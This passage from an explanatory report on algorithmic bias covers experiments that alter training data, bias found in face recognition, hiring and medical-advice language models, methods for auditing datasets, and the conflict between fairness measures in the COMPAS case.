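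*Position* notes that models' behaviour varies with dialect and even with names, so some users get a worse product. It adds that testing a finished model does not show where in training the failure began, and it cites recent evidence that bias from pretraining persists through later training. Pronouns are easier to study than names because a researcher can replace "he" with "she" throughout a text and train the model again.

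### Experiments that change only the data

Experiments that change one property of the data and hold the rest of the training fixed give stronger evidence of what causes a bias than a comparison of two ordinary datasets does. Such a comparison can't show which difference between the datasets caused the bias.

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) started from 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients, labelled with 14 conditions such as pneumonia and hernia. They built training sets in which images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the total. They kept the sets the same size and matched the number of cases of each disease between the sexes, so that a shortage of sick women could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits and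 tested each model on men and women separately.

Models trained on X-rays from only one sex did worse on the other. Even when 25% of the images came from the minority sex, the average result for that sex was significantly worse than with balanced data. Larrazabal and colleagues confirmed the pattern with three types of neural network and a second collection of 224,316 X-rays.

A model trained on equal numbers of men and women did not differ significantly in its performance on women from one trained only on women, although it had seen half as many images of women. The same was true for men. Balancing the data worked much better here than in the cut-off example, presumably because a neural network can learn what a disease looks like in both sexes, while a single cut-off has to favour one group or split the errors between them. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so the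 test could not show whether radiologists missed a disease more often in women.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment on pronouns in language models. The researchers had saved copies of their models at many points during training. For models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, they went back to the copy saved 7% before the end and repeated the remaining training on the same text in the same order, changing only masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For a model with 1.4 billion adjustable numbers, they also tried changing the pronouns in the last 21% of training.

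They then tested the models on WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. Each retrained model favoured the stereotyped pronoun less often than the original had, and the largest went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Bias also fell on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, though its scores moved erratically during training and may be unreliable. The retraining barely changed the models' general language ability.

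Removing "he" from billions of words is too crude a method for building a product, but it shows that the pronouns caused part of the bias, because nothing else about the training differed. It also shows that a change late in training can outweigh much of what the model learned earlier.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a smaller and more precise change to OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public. They identified occupations for which the model showed a gender stereotype, then found documents that mentioned those occupations and swapped only the stereotyped pronouns. If the model associated an occupation with men, "he" became "she", and vice versa. The swaps altered between 0.4% and 0.7% of the word fragments in a short stretch of training.

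Nadkarni and colleagues found that bias fell in both of the model sizes they tried, for occupations stereotyped as male and as female. The smaller model was more biased initially and improved more. Each comparison used only 18 to 91 pairs of test sentences, all chosen because the model had shown bias on them, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the model's bias fell overall. Repeating identical training also gave slightly different results, which the researchers attributed to how the work was divided among processors, so they ran each version three times.

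Some of a model's behaviour comes from documents that have no obvious connection with that behaviour. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The model got fewer of these facts right, but still did far better than if it had always given the most common answer. If biases work similarly, some of the association between women and low-paid jobs may remain even after an engineer removes every document that openly links them.

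Adding a small amount of data can also have uneven effects. Wang and colleagues added 20 genuine top-scoring answers by English learners to the training data for each of their five questions. On one question, the extra gap the model created fell from about 1 percentage point to a quarter of a point. On another, it rose from 1.6 points to 1.7. The results varied a good deal between repeated runs, so the rise may be noise, but adding 20 good examples clearly did not reduce the gap reliably.

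### Is bias "a data problem"?

These experiments show that data can cause bias. Researchers still disagree about how much of the bias comes from the data and how much comes from engineers' choices about the model.

The best-known argument about biased data took place on Twitter in June 2020, after researchers at Duke University released PULSE, a program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. Given a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a picture of a white man. VentureBeat reported that it also made Muhammad Ali white and gave Asian women white features. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, replied that she was "sick of this framing" (Synced, 2020).

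According to an account of the exchange in The Gradient, Gebru objected that "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias". LeCun answered that he had never said data was the only cause, and he listed others, including the model's design, its training objective and the way people use it. But he maintained that data had become the main cause, because modern networks learn their own features from raw data. Engineers used to choose a model's features by hand, and their choices were a major source of bias.

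The evidence is mixed on whether training data caused PULSE's racial bias. Its creators blamed the racial imbalance in that data. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that the system's accuracy with respect to race was between 79% and 90% when it was trained on a more diverse dataset. But PULSE searches the faces that a separate model, StyleGAN, can generate. According to a news report held by the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama by starting that search from different random points, without changing the StyleGAN model or its training data.

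The cut-off example suggests why both can be true. With 900 applicants from A and 100 from B, a cut-off of 50 gives the lowest average error. If the engineer instead tells the program to minimize the higher of the two groups' error rates, it will choose 45, which halves the number of qualified members of B who miss an interview but raises the overall error from 1% to 5%. If she keeps the original objective but trains on 400 members of A and 600 of B, the best cut-off will be 40. Either change helps B, so she could call either the data or the objective the cause, depending on which she takes as given.

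Some of the 2020 argument was about responsibility. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that LeCun's framing lets an algorithm's designers avoid thinking about their own assumptions. An engineer who believes that bias comes from the data may leave the problem to whoever collected the data, even if she could have reduced the harm by choosing a different objective.

*Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (Hooker, 2021) argues that a model's design, as well as its data, affects how much harm it does, and that changing the design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. One design choice is how long to train. Models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early can reduce accuracy more for a small group than for a large one. Hooker gives the example of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can learn from any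 one person's record. The model can still learn a large group's patterns because many records repeat them, but it may miss a small group's.

Hooker also doubted that engineers can usually fix the data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, she argued that they would have to know in advance which characteristics matter and have complete, reliable labels for them. Larrazabal and colleagues, for example, could balance their X-rays by sex only because the collections recorded each patient's sex, which most public datasets of that kind did not.

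Data still plays a large role in her examples. Early stopping and differential privacy harm small groups more because those groups supply fewer records. If each group supplied the same number of records, and the records were equally varied, much of that difference might disappear. Her argument is more useful for deciding where to look for a remedy than for showing that data matters less than people think.

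*Position* examines whether anyone can predict a model's bias from its data and training method. Developers can use results from smaller models to forecast fairly accurately how well a larger one will predict text, but there is no comparable theory for bias. Suppose a company wants the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each occupation to match American employment statistics. Matching that share in the training pictures is not enough, partly because models can amplify a skew, and the paper says no existing training method reliably produces the desired result.

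Stella Biderman led both *Pythia* and *Position*, which argues for the kind of research that *Pythia* made possible. *Position* criticizes work on gender bias for not yet building on such experiments. This is a little too harsh, since Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the pronoun experiment on a newer family of models, but their results also fit the main claim of *Position*. They could predict that swapping pronouns would reduce the stereotype, but had to retrain the models to find out by how much. Similarly, an engineer may have good reason to expect that a dataset will disadvantage a particular group, but she usually can't calculate the size of the effect from the data alone.

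## What harm has been found in real systems?

Researchers who test a commercial system can seldom see its training data, let alone retrain the system on different data. They can measure whether it treats some groups worse, but they usually have to guess why. Most evidence about real systems therefore shows unequal results without showing that biased data caused them. Many of these tests also examine just the system's output, but a wrong match or a low score harms someone only if a police officer or a recruiter acts on it.

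### Face recognition

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries. One program was wrong about 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but no program was wrong about more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had improved their programs, most of all for darker-skinned women. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, was wrong about 31% of those women. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data could explain these results, but the researchers did not have access to that data in either study.

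Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. A face-recognition program scores how similar two photographs are and counts them as a match if the score exceeds a threshold. It can miss a true match (a false negative) or match two different people (a false positive). According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, *Gender Shades* prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to measure how these errors vary between groups.

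For its 2019 study, NIST used 18.27 million photographs. Its main finding was that, for many algorithms but not all, groups differed much more in false positives than in false negatives. False positives can also do more damage. Someone whose phone fails to recognise her can try again, but a false positive in a police search can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, updated in 2025, explains the two errors differently. Poor lighting can cause false negatives for people with dark skin. False positives vary between groups even in excellent photographs, possibly because the training images under-represent some groups. NIST can't confirm this from its tests, because companies submit their algorithms without the training data.

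Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2019. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) said that algorithms could find his 2004 portrait among photographs of 12 million other people, using a full-profile picture of him taken ten years later. But error rates still differ widely between groups. In one of his examples, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database wrongly returned a match about 1 time in 16, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

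### A British police database

In December 2025 the British government published a test of the program that police across the UK use to search about 19 million custody photographs. Researchers for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) searched for 401 volunteers in a smaller database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. When a volunteer's own photograph was in the database, the program ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

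The researchers then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database, so any match was wrong. With the threshold at 0.8, the program returned a wrong match in 0.04% of searches for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The figure was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so a few faces could change that percentage a lot, but the difference between the sexes was statistically significant.

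With the threshold at 0.9, the program made no wrong matches, but it missed more of the right ones. It found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. Police could therefore avoid the false matches by changing the threshold, without retraining the program, if they accepted missing some suspects.

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had successfully lobbied to keep using a biased system. The forces had objected that a more accurate alternative gave them fewer leads. The biased system dated from 2020, and its maker had since released several better versions.

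A wrong match may harm someone in the database who looks similar, not the person in the search photograph. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) said that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that police must find other evidence before they act on one. The department has also bought a new algorithm, which it said can run at settings where results do not differ significantly between groups. But the APCC, the association of the elected commissioners who oversee the police, said in a statement that police had been using the technology without adequate safeguards. Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reported that the commissioners knew of no individual whom the bias had harmed, but attributed this to luck.

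Live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, has a better record in London. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and that they led to 962 arrests. Ten false alerts are too few to compare error rates between groups reliably. Essex Police paused its live system after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to Biometric Update.

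### Wrongful arrests

American police have arrested innocent people after false face recognition matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases up to March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Woodruff is Black, as are the men in two other cases that Grother's talk covers, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

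These cases are the clearest evidence of serious harm to individuals, but they are poor evidence about its cause. Nobody has published how many face recognition searches police ran, so we can't calculate an error rate for any group from these cases. The number of wrongful arrests may be higher, because a suspect may never learn that police used face recognition. Officers also made mistakes unrelated to the training data, such as failing to check the video in Woodruff's case.

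The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system's errors led staff to confront or search innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. They noted that false positives were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

### Hiring and the paired test

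Researchers test face recognition systems by comparing error rates between groups of people. For hiring systems, they can use a paired test, which submits the same case twice with only one trait changed. Economists first used this method on human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

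In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models. They created 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for about 6,000 real American job advertisements and asked each model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. The two applicants in each pair differed only in name.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the white name, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name. The gap between the two acceptance rates was therefore

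(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points.

If names made no difference, the pairs with different answers should split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 953 to 443 would almost never occur by chance.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

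Gao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference in its pretraining text, and that developers reversed it in newer models through later stages of training. They tested neither explanation. They also tried only one model from 2023, so they can't show that older models in general favoured white men.

A model that recommends women for interviews more often than men may still suggest paying them less. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. They asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%. With GPT-4o-mini acting as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899 a year.

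The male and female versions also differed in stereotypical wording, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. To separate the two effects, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the CVs and varied the wording independently of the name, title and pronouns. The stereotypically male wording raised the estimate in all four models they tried. The male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when the prompt described a senior expert with fairness training. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

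Results from other experiments also conflict. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs, giving women higher scores and Black men lower ones. A test of race or sex alone could miss that pattern. They also cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple instructions to avoid bias failed once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

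Some models score a CV differently when it includes a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names to otherwise identical CVs without them. A version of Gemini gave an underqualified applicant lower scores when the CV had a name, whether male or female. A version of Claude gave a well-qualified applicant higher scores in the same comparison.

These experiments use models on their own, but many employers leave the final decision to a person. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose applicants with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants also favoured that race, in up to 90% of cases. The researchers built the bias into the recommendations, so the experiment shows how bias can spread to a human decision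 but not how it arises in a model.

### What paired tests miss

A paired test is good at detecting whether a system reacts to a trait, because the two cases are otherwise the same. This is also its main weakness, because the test misses bias that depends on the details it keeps the same. For example, the hypothetical hiring model gives lower scores to CVs that mention netball. If a researcher changes "Emily" to "Ryan" but leaves netball in both CVs, the model will score them equally, and the test will find no bias even though the model puts women at a disadvantage in practice. Similarly, a test that changes only names will miss prejudice against a dialect.

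Names are also imperfect signals of race. They suggest education, income and citizenship too, so a model may be reacting to any of these. The test checks only whether a model treats both members of a pair equally, so a model that wrongly rejects both members of every pair would pass.

Researchers must also choose a prompt, and their choice can change the result. They need to repeat each request because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Otherwise, they may mistake random variation for bias.

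### Medical advice

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test of medical advice in which Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same medical details. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations.

All nine models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients whose notes described them as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

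UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias, Potential for Misdiagnosis* reports that these differences in medical advice did not match what doctors would recommend. Some differences can be appropriate, since some conditions are more common in certain groups. Changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, one of the nine models. The study did not trace the patterns to training data, though doctors' past decisions and stereotypes in web text are plausible sources.

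A test of newer models found much smaller effects. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied the patient's stated race and sex. All three models changed some recommendations. For example, GPT-5.4 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients, a difference of 0.05 points on a five-point scale from monitoring to surgery.

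The models agreed on the diagnosis only slightly more often than chance, so a patient's result depended more on which model the dentist used than on any racial label. Saravi and colleagues did not check which diagnoses were correct, so they describe their results as sensitivity to demographic details, not clinical bias. Their comparison case was not neutral either, since filling in race and sex as "Not stated" gave different results from leaving those fields out.

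These two studies are not enough to conclude that medical bias has almost disappeared, because Saravi and colleagues did not vary income, housing or sexuality, which produced some of the largest differences in the earlier study. Every patient in their test was 42 years old and had private dental insurance. Models made outside the United States can also give biased medical advice. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

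Saravi and colleagues cite a review in which more than 90% of the studies that tested for racial or ethnic bias found it. Bias may be less common than this, because researchers may be less likely to publish tests that find none.

To find out whether a system misses real disease more often in one group, researchers must compare its diagnoses with the patients' actual conditions, which paired tests don't do. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on large public collections of X-rays and counted how often the models labeled a sick patient healthy. This happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes.

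Their study did not isolate the cause, but other medical research has. Larrazabal and colleagues isolated it by varying the share of women's X-rays in the training data, and other researchers traced the health algorithm's bias against Black patients to its use of cost as the label.

### Age and sex in pictures and text

Representational harm is harder to measure, because researchers need to know what an accurate portrayal would look like. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) chose to study age because they could check portrayals of it against American census data, which show no systematic age difference between working men and women.

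A study of nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube found that women looked younger than men, or were younger, in all five sources. Among celebrities, whose ages are public, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men in pictures on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. The gap was wider for jobs with higher status and pay, but these correlations were weak, at about 0.1.

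Guilbeault and colleagues found that nine language models associated women with youth. They then asked GPT-4o mini to write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, using male and female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average and gave them 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

When asked to score the CVs out of 100, the model gave higher scores to older applicants, especially older men. The extra benefit for men was small, at about 0.04 points per year of age, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Among young applicants, the model scored women higher than men. Comparing average scores for men and women could therefore hide two opposite biases.

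The pictures also affected people's guesses about workers' ages. In an experiment that 459 Americans completed, Guilbeault and colleagues asked some participants to find and upload pictures of people in various occupations, and asked a control group to search for unrelated things such as apples. When guessing the age of workers in an occupation, participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 5.5 years lower, on average, than those who had uploaded a picture of a man. Participants chose their own pictures, so some of this difference may reflect what they already believed. Compared with the control group, those who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 1.8 years lower, and those who uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.6 years higher.

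Training data is a likely cause, since online pictures and text show the same distortion as the models' answers. But Guilbeault and colleagues did not train a model on corrected data to see whether the distortion would disappear.

### Why one person can rarely prove bias

A rejected applicant would have to submit the same CV under another name, to the same model with the same prompt, to find out whether her name mattered. Employers rarely give applicants that access.

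Even if her test produced a different answer, it would show only that the model's answer depended on a particular name, not that the model treats Black applicants worse in general. An applicant with another Black name might have succeeded. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of the pairs that Gao and colleagues tested, but in almost a third of those it favored the Black applicant.

People wrongly identified by face recognition can often prove the error, but they can't prove from a single case that the system is biased. Woodruff could show that she was not the woman in the video. But white people get false matches too, so she could not show from her arrest alone that the system makes more of them for Black people. To test for that, researchers need to run thousands of searches with people whose identity they already know.

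Outsiders may not know that there is anything to test. British police had been able to search their national database by face since 2013, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, did not learn of the bias in these searches until late 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, since the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Someone whose photograph came up in a search would have been much less likely than the regulator to learn of the bias.

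### Which effects persist in newer systems

| Effect | Most recent results | What else changes it | Is training data the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More false face matches for some groups | Large gaps remained in 2026 | Threshold, age of the software | Suspected |
| Wrong guesses of women's sex from photographs | Fell sharply between 2018 and 2019 in the three programs first tested | Which company's program | Suspected |
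| Preference for white or male applicants at interview | Absent or reversed in models from 2024 onwards | Prompt, CV, later training | Suspected |
| Higher salary estimates for men | Present in all five models in a 2026 study | Wording of the CV, role in the prompt | Not tested |
| Medical advice that varies with identity | Present in 2026, but small for race and sex in dentistry | Prompt, choice of model | Suspected |
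| Missed disease on X-rays | Women and several disadvantaged groups did worse in 2021 | Choice of label | Shown for imbalance between the sexes |
| Women shown as younger than men | Present in a 2024 model | Not tested | Suspected |

The evidence of persistent bias is strongest for false face matches. NIST and the National Physical Laboratory both found this bias, using different algorithms, photographs and methods. Better algorithms make fewer errors and so put fewer people at risk, but the remaining errors can still fall mainly on a few groups.

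The hiring results vary much more. Newer models often favour the groups that engineers would expect them to harm. Rejecting an applicant for having a white or male name is also an allocative harm. Engineers therefore can't assume that a model will repeat the prejudices in its pretraining text, or that a reversal in one test will also appear in tests of salaries or with a different prompt.

Small gaps can also affect many people. A gap of 2.1 percentage points would make no difference to most applicants, but if a model with that gap screened a million applications from Black candidates, they would receive about 21,000 fewer interviews than if the same applications had white-sounding names. Human recruiters have prejudices too, but they don't all share the same ones. If many employers use the same model, it may underrate the same applicant at each of them.

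## How can a team tell whether a dataset is too biased for its purpose?

Before training a model on a dataset, a team can write down what the data is for, find out where it came from, count the people in it and check some of the labels by hand. It can then train a trial model and compare the model's mistakes across groups. The team still has to decide which differences matter and how large a difference it will accept.

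### State the use

The engineer at the hypothetical hiring company could start by writing down that the model will choose which engineering job applicants the recruiters call, and that rejected applicants will get no second look. From this she can work out who might be harmed (women, older applicants, people writing in a second language) and which mistake would hurt them most (rejecting someone who could do the job).

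Before it sees any results, a team should write down how large a gap between groups would stop the project. Otherwise, a manager who wants to launch the model can call any gap acceptable once the results are in. Recent laws and standards offer little help in choosing the figure. They call for checks on bias in data, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes them as vague about what a team must do.

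### Read or write a datasheet

A datasheet records how a dataset was made, what it contains and what it should not be used for. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, borrowing it from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* lists questions under seven headings, from why someone created the dataset to who will maintain it.

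Several of the questions are directly about bias. If the dataset is a sample, what is it a sample of? Which groups does it identify, and how many people are in each? What did the creators remove when they cleaned the data, and did they keep the original? Engineers would have learned about C4's blocklist from an honest answer about cleaning, and they could have measured the damage with a saved copy of the original.

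The hiring records have no datasheet, so the engineer would have to write one. She may find that nobody knows which offices the records came from. Even so, *Datasheets for Datasets* recommends answering as many questions as possible. Writing "unknown" is useful too, because the next team can then see what it can't assume.

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about two years and tried them on product teams at two large American technology companies. They first put the legal and ethical questions in a separate section, but found that teams were more likely to answer them when they were spread among the other sections. They also advise against automating the process, because they want the people who create a dataset to think about it.

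### Compare group shares

Next, the engineer compares each group's share of the dataset with its share of the people the model will serve. Men supplied 70% of the company's records and women 30%. That imbalance is no cause for alarm if women will also make up 30% of future applicants, but it matters more if the company plans to recruit in a country where half the applicants will be women.

A shortage of examples may do less harm than people often assume. Ceccon and colleagues took seven datasets, covering subjects such as income, credit and skin disease, and deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but not from the test data. They then compared the groups' true positive rates, which in a hiring model would be the share of suitable applicants the model recommends.

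The Adult dataset records whether people earn more than $50,000. With all the women included, the true positive rate was 8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Deleting 80% of the women barely changed the gap (9 points), but deleting all of them widened it to 21. Deleting the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of eight such comparisons.

The other was for women in chest X-rays, where the gap grew from 1 point to 6, in the same direction as Larrazabal and colleagues' X-ray results. Most of the other datasets are tables with fairly few columns, and their main results come from simple models. A system that must learn what a group's faces or voices are like may need many more examples.

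Group shares also don't show which members of a group are missing. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) points out that two widely used credit datasets record defaults only for people who were already a firm's customers. The firm also set their credit limits, which affected how likely they were to default. Such a dataset could contain the right proportion of women but include only those the lender had accepted as customers.

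### Audit a sample of labels

Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels did much more damage than missing people. In the Adult data, they relabelled 20% of the high-earning women as lower earners. The gap rose from 8 points to 21, as much as it had when they deleted every woman. In the X-rays, the same rate of mislabelling raised it from 1 point to 9. When they mislabelled all the positive cases in the disadvantaged group, the gap reached 55 points in the Adult data and 48 in the X-rays.

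When a fifth of those cases were mislabelled, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training altogether gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, although most of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. A team that adds more women to its data without checking their labels may therefore make its model worse for women.

To audit the hiring labels, the engineer could randomly pick applications from 100 rejected men and 100 rejected women, hide the names and the recruiters' decisions, and ask experienced staff to judge them. If the staff would have interviewed 10 of the men and 25 of the women, that would be good evidence that the recruiters turned away suitable women more often than suitable men.

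If the gap didn't appear, the labels could still be biased, because the staff might share the recruiters' prejudices. An outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the person is a better check. For example, a team could compare a radiologist's labels with biopsy results.

Ceccon and colleagues also propose an automatic check. The team trains a model on the data and measures how reliably it ranks positive cases above negative ones in each group. If the model does this worse for women, the women's labels may contain more errors. But the researchers tested this check on labels they had changed at random. If a recruiter always marks down the same kind of CV, a model can predict the resulting labels very well, so the check could miss a consistent prejudice.

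### Test for proxies

To find out whether the other columns reveal an applicant's sex, the engineer can train a separate model to predict sex from those columns alone. A common measure of such a model's performance is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

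At the hypothetical company, predicting an applicant's sex from whether their CV mentions netball alone gives an AUC of 0.69. A model that uses every column can do far better. Ceccon and colleagues predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 in the Adult data and 0.998 in the chest X-rays.

A high score makes biased labels more dangerous. In the two datasets with the weakest proxies, where the AUC for race was below 0.7, even mislabelling all the disadvantaged group's positive cases did not significantly widen the gap in true positive rates. Data with a high score may still be usable, since a proxy can also help a model interpret a group's records correctly. The team needs to know people's sex or race to run this check, and the law may limit its use of that information.

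### Train a trial model

The engineer can now train a model and measure its error rate for each group on applicants it has not seen. In the earlier example, the model was wrong about 8% of 800 men and 18% of 200 women. She should report a range with each figure, because another 200 women would have given a slightly different result. She can use a 95% confidence interval, which is calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. For the men, the interval runs from 6% to 10%.

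The width of the women's range depends on how many women she tests.

| Women tested | Misjudged | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 18% | 5% to 48% |
| 50 | 9 | 18% | 10% to 31% |
| 200 | 36 | 18% | 13% to 24% |
| 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 16% to 21% |

If a team tests a model on only 11 women and it gets two wrong, the error rate is 18%, but one more mistake would raise it to 27%. With so few women, the model might be more accurate for women than for men, or it might be wrong about nearly half of all women. If the error rate were still 18% in a test of 200 women, the team could be fairly confident that the model does worse for women than for men.

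The more specific her question, the fewer cases she has to answer it. If only 60 of the 200 women are suitable for the job, she has 60 cases from which to estimate how often the model rejects suitable women. If six of those are over 50, she can say almost nothing about suitable older women. Ceccon and colleagues had this problem with a dataset on German borrowers, about a fifth of whom were 25 or younger. Over ten runs, the gap between older and younger borrowers averaged 7 points, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

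A team that finds no significant difference in a small test hasn't shown that the groups fare equally. It can get a clearer answer by testing more people from the smaller group. Their share of the test data can be larger than their share of applicants, because the team calculates each group's error rate separately.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

A model can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same proportion of Black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

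Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, and that in these circumstances one more or less followed from the other. She used ProPublica's records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any group:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
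- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool rates high-risk.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,200 people, and a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both. In group A the base rate is 50%, so 600 people reoffend. The tool rates 65% of them high-risk, which is 390 people. Those 390 must be 60% of everyone it rates high-risk, so it also gives that rating to 260 of the 600 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 43%.

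In group B the base rate is 30%, so 360 people reoffend and the tool rates 234 of them high-risk. By the same reasoning, it also rates 156 of the 840 people who do not reoffend high-risk, or 19%. The tool is equally reliable for both groups, but people in A who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as those in B.

If judges sentenced everyone rated high-risk to two years more than everyone else, the people in A who would not have reoffended would serve about six months more, on average, than their counterparts in B.

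The team could lower A's false positive rate to 19%, but only by changing A's PPV or FNR. If it kept the PPV at 0.6, the tool would miss 72% of A's reoffenders instead of 35%. If it managed to keep the FNR at 0.35, the PPV in A would rise to 0.78, so a high-risk rating would mean a 78% chance of reoffending for a member of A and 60% for a member of B. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool's high-risk ratings are never wrong.

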